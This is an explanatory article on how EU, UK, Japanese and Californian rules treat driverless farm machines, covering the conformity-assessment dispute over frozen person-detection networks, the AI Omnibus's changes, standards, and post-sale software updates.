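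Two entries in Part A concern learned software, one covering safety components sold separately and the other covering systems embedded in a machine. Both apply only to "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole machine.

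Driverless operation is not on either list. A combine that detects people with radar and hand-written rules does not need assessment by a notified body, regardless of how well it detects them, as long as its manufacturer builds the detector into the machine and declares conformity itself. The European Commission can revise the lists using accident data from member states (European Commission, 2025), but little such data exists for driverless farm machines.

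### Does a frozen network count?

Most manufacturers would train a person-detection network before sale and then freeze it, so its weights don't change while the machine is working. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which is why there is a dispute over whether the term covers such a network.

Intertek, a testing company, argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025) that even a frozen network counts as "self-evolving", because it evolved during training and the result shows during operation. On this reading, the deciding factor is whether the system can respond flexibly to new inputs, not when it learned. Intertek would gain business from such a broad reading, but the Regulation's text offers some support for it. The Regulation forbids hazardous changes to settings during learning, so few manufacturers could let a safety function keep learning after sale. If "self-evolving"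 meant only such functions, the two entries in Part A would apply to almost nothing.

The narrow reading of "self-evolving" relies on the term's ordinary meaning. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so it doesn't evolve. If lawmakers had meant to cover every trained network, they could have written "machine learning" and left out "self-evolving". The risk assessment rule also refers to evolution during the machine's life, which suggests changes after sale.

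Each reading therefore leaves part of the text with little purpose, and the wording alone doesn't settle the dispute. The Commission's guide might help. According to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on CE marking, the Commission planned to publish it in the fourth quarter of 2026. But the guide will not be binding, so a court could still disagree with it.

The choice of reading changes who checks the essential requirements, but not the requirements themselves. Until the question is settled, it is safer to involve a notified body for a frozen detector. An unnecessary assessment takes time and money, but authorities can take the product off the market if the manufacturer skips a required one.

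### Two worked cases

If a combine uses a frozen neural network to detect people and stop the machine, the network performs a safety function. On the broad reading, the manufacturer needs a notified body to assess the detector. On the narrow reading, a built-in detector matches neither entry in Part A, so the manufacturer can declare conformity itself.

The answer can differ if another company sells the same detector separately as a safety component. Part B includes protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. Even under the narrow reading, the supplier needs a notified body unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements, including those for AI. The dispute therefore matters most for detectors that manufacturers build into their own machines.

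**A steering network behind a conventional safety channel.** The network proposes a steering angle, and hand-written software limits the angle and speed and stops the machine at the field boundary. Because the conventional channel performs the safety functions, the network alone does not require a notified body on either reading. But the manufacturer's safety case must then not rely on the network. If the safety channel uses a learned person detector to set its speed limit, that detector performs a safety function and the first case applies.

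| System | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen person detector, built in | Notified body | Manufacturer's own assessment |
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant |
| Person detector that keeps learning | Notified body | Notified body |
| Steering network behind a conventional channel | Manufacturer's own assessment | Manufacturer's own assessment |

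The table assumes that the Machinery Regulation applies, so it may not hold for a type-approved tractor.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) classify AI in products by its relevance to safety and by whether the product requires third-party assessment. The British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that the second condition covers products in both parts of Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, even if the manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Products outside that annex can't be high-risk under this rule.

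The dispute over frozen networks therefore also affects classification under the AI Act. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector built into a combine does not need assessment by a notified body and falls outside the Act's high-risk category.

The European Union's AI Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, whereas sector-specific law has to impose them on products in Section B. Tractor type-approval was already in Section B.

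The duties that will no longer apply directly to machinery include several that concern robustness:

- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself and its surroundings.
- The training and test data must be sufficiently representative and suit the setting in which people will use the system. For a harvester's person detector, street images alone would probably not be enough.
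- The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs and allow for human oversight.
- After sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

None of these duties had begun to apply to AI in products. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect these duties. It will do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the member states. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own high-risk duties begin for products that remain in Section A. For the first 18 months of the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers therefore need to meet only its existing requirements. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under that Regulation, they can use those published under the AI Act to show that a high-risk system complies.

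Supporters want to spare manufacturers a double assessment. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the whole machine. The British department expects one set of tests and documents to be enough.

The saving may be smaller than it appears, because the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine its risk and quality management with their existing systems. In 2025, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery also advised that a notified body for machinery could check the AI requirements without a full appointment under the AI Act. Manufacturers would still have had to comply with both laws, but they might have needed only one notified body.

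The main objection is that workers could have weaker protection. The Commission only has to reflect the "relevant" requirements, and nobody can judge the result until it publishes the rules. EUROGIP also thinks the outcome depends on what the rules contain. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system, but this duty is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. Farm workers near a driverless harvester would then have to rely on other employment law for that information.

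The law requires the change to keep the level of protection consistent, so the rules will not necessarily become weaker. Whether the new rules require representative data and monitoring after sale will be a useful test, because the Machinery Regulation's current requirements for control systems are much less specific about both.

### Is ISO 18497 a harmonised standard?

ISO 18497 has a European edition, which counts as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation only if the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal.

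In April 2026, the European Commission was still reviewing about 670 standards from the old directive, according to the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). It planned to restrict some of them where they did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI, and had not yet published its first list of standards under the new Regulation. The minutes don't mention ISO 18497, so a manufacturer should check the Official Journal before relying on that standard.

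The legal presumption that follows from publication would also cover only the requirements that the standard addresses. The European edition of Part 3, for example, leaves out stopping. Without the presumption, the manufacturer of a combine with a built-in detector can still follow the standard and declare conformity, but it has to show by other means that its design meets the requirements.

Standards for the new duties are late. EN 50742, a standard on protection against corruption, was due in October 2026, three months before the Regulation applies. Several groups asked to delay the cybersecurity rules, but in April the Commission did not expect a delay.

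Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. A manufacturer whose product must meet new AI or cybersecurity requirements can obtain a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements.

### Software updates after sale

Someone who substantially modifies a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess it again. Under the Machinery Regulation, a software change can count as a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

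1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its existing safety control system, or it needs extra measures for stability or strength.

If a dealer installs software that raises a harvester's top speed from 12 to 20 km/h, the required detection distance roughly doubles, as calculated earlier. If the machine needs additional sensors and a new braking rule as a result, the dealer has made a substantial modification and legally becomes the manufacturer.

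A planned update from the original manufacturer does not meet the first condition, so the definition does not treat the updated machine as new, even if the update retrains the network or replaces the entire person detector. The manufacturer must still ensure that the updated machine is safe and, if a notified body approved the detector, tell that body about any change that could affect compliance.

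The third condition leaves another gap when a dealer makes the person detector less sensitive. The change raises the risk, but it may not count as a substantial modification because restoring the old setting would remove the added risk without any new protective device. The rules on corruption still require the machine to record the change. The machine must also be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, so investigators could find out which version was running at the time of an accident.

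### Rules outside the EU

The United Kingdom has two systems. The EU's Machinery Regulation, as amended by the Omnibus, applies in Northern Ireland. Great Britain still has its own 2008 machinery regulations but accepts machines that meet EU requirements and carry the CE marking. The government plans to bring the British rules into line with the Machinery Regulation and is considering what to require for AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk conditions.

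Japan relies on its national safety guideline and NARO's tests. Neither is a legal condition of sale, unlike the CE marking, which a manufacturer needs to sell a machine covered by the Machinery Regulation in the EU.

In the United States, manufacturers do not need federal safety approval to sell a tractor. Federal workplace law requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards and has older rules on subjects such as roll-over protection, but it has no specific rule for driverless tractors. States can set stricter rules, and California has done so.

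According to Hampton's *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors*, California's rule dates from 1977. It requires self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may leave the normal driving position only under narrow conditions, including a speed limit of 2 mph (3.2 km/h) and a requirement to stay within 10 feet (3 m) of the controls. The rule applies to employers, so it restricts how farms use tractors but not whether manufacturers may sell them.

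The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board has rejected two petitions to change the rule. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers submitted the first in November 2018, according to the board's *Amended Petition Decision*. Monarch Tractor submitted the second in 2021. The board rejected it four to three in June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*. Several board members criticised Monarch's field trial for leaving out farmworker unions and other worker representatives, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*.

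Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the rule, later clarified in a memo that farms may use driverless machines if no workers are in the danger zone. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* says this essentially limits the machines to empty fields. In the EU, by contrast, a driverless harvester may work in an open field if it can detect people and meets the other requirements.

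The board ordered a review in November 2024. Its advisory committee, with members from industry, labour groups and universities, met three times in 2025. Staff then drafted options for a new rule but did not publish them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported on 31 August that the board had not started formal rulemaking and that none of its agendas that year had included the subject. The 2022 refusal is therefore still the board's latest known decision on the rule itself.

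A lack of data has contributed to the delay. Michael Miiller, who represented wine grape growers on the committee, said that labour unions wanted evidence from Californian farms, but that nobody could collect it under the existing rule. Monarch had permission to run a trial, but its tractors operated in fields without workers, so the trial couldn't provide the missing data.

Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* describes a proposal to begin with small machines, which are less likely to injure anyone. The proposal would cover machines under 500 pounds (227 kg) and 20 horsepower that travel at no more than 2 mph. These limits would exclude every tractor discussed here and even the vineyard robots now working at night in Mendocino County, which weigh about 900 pounds (408 kg) each.
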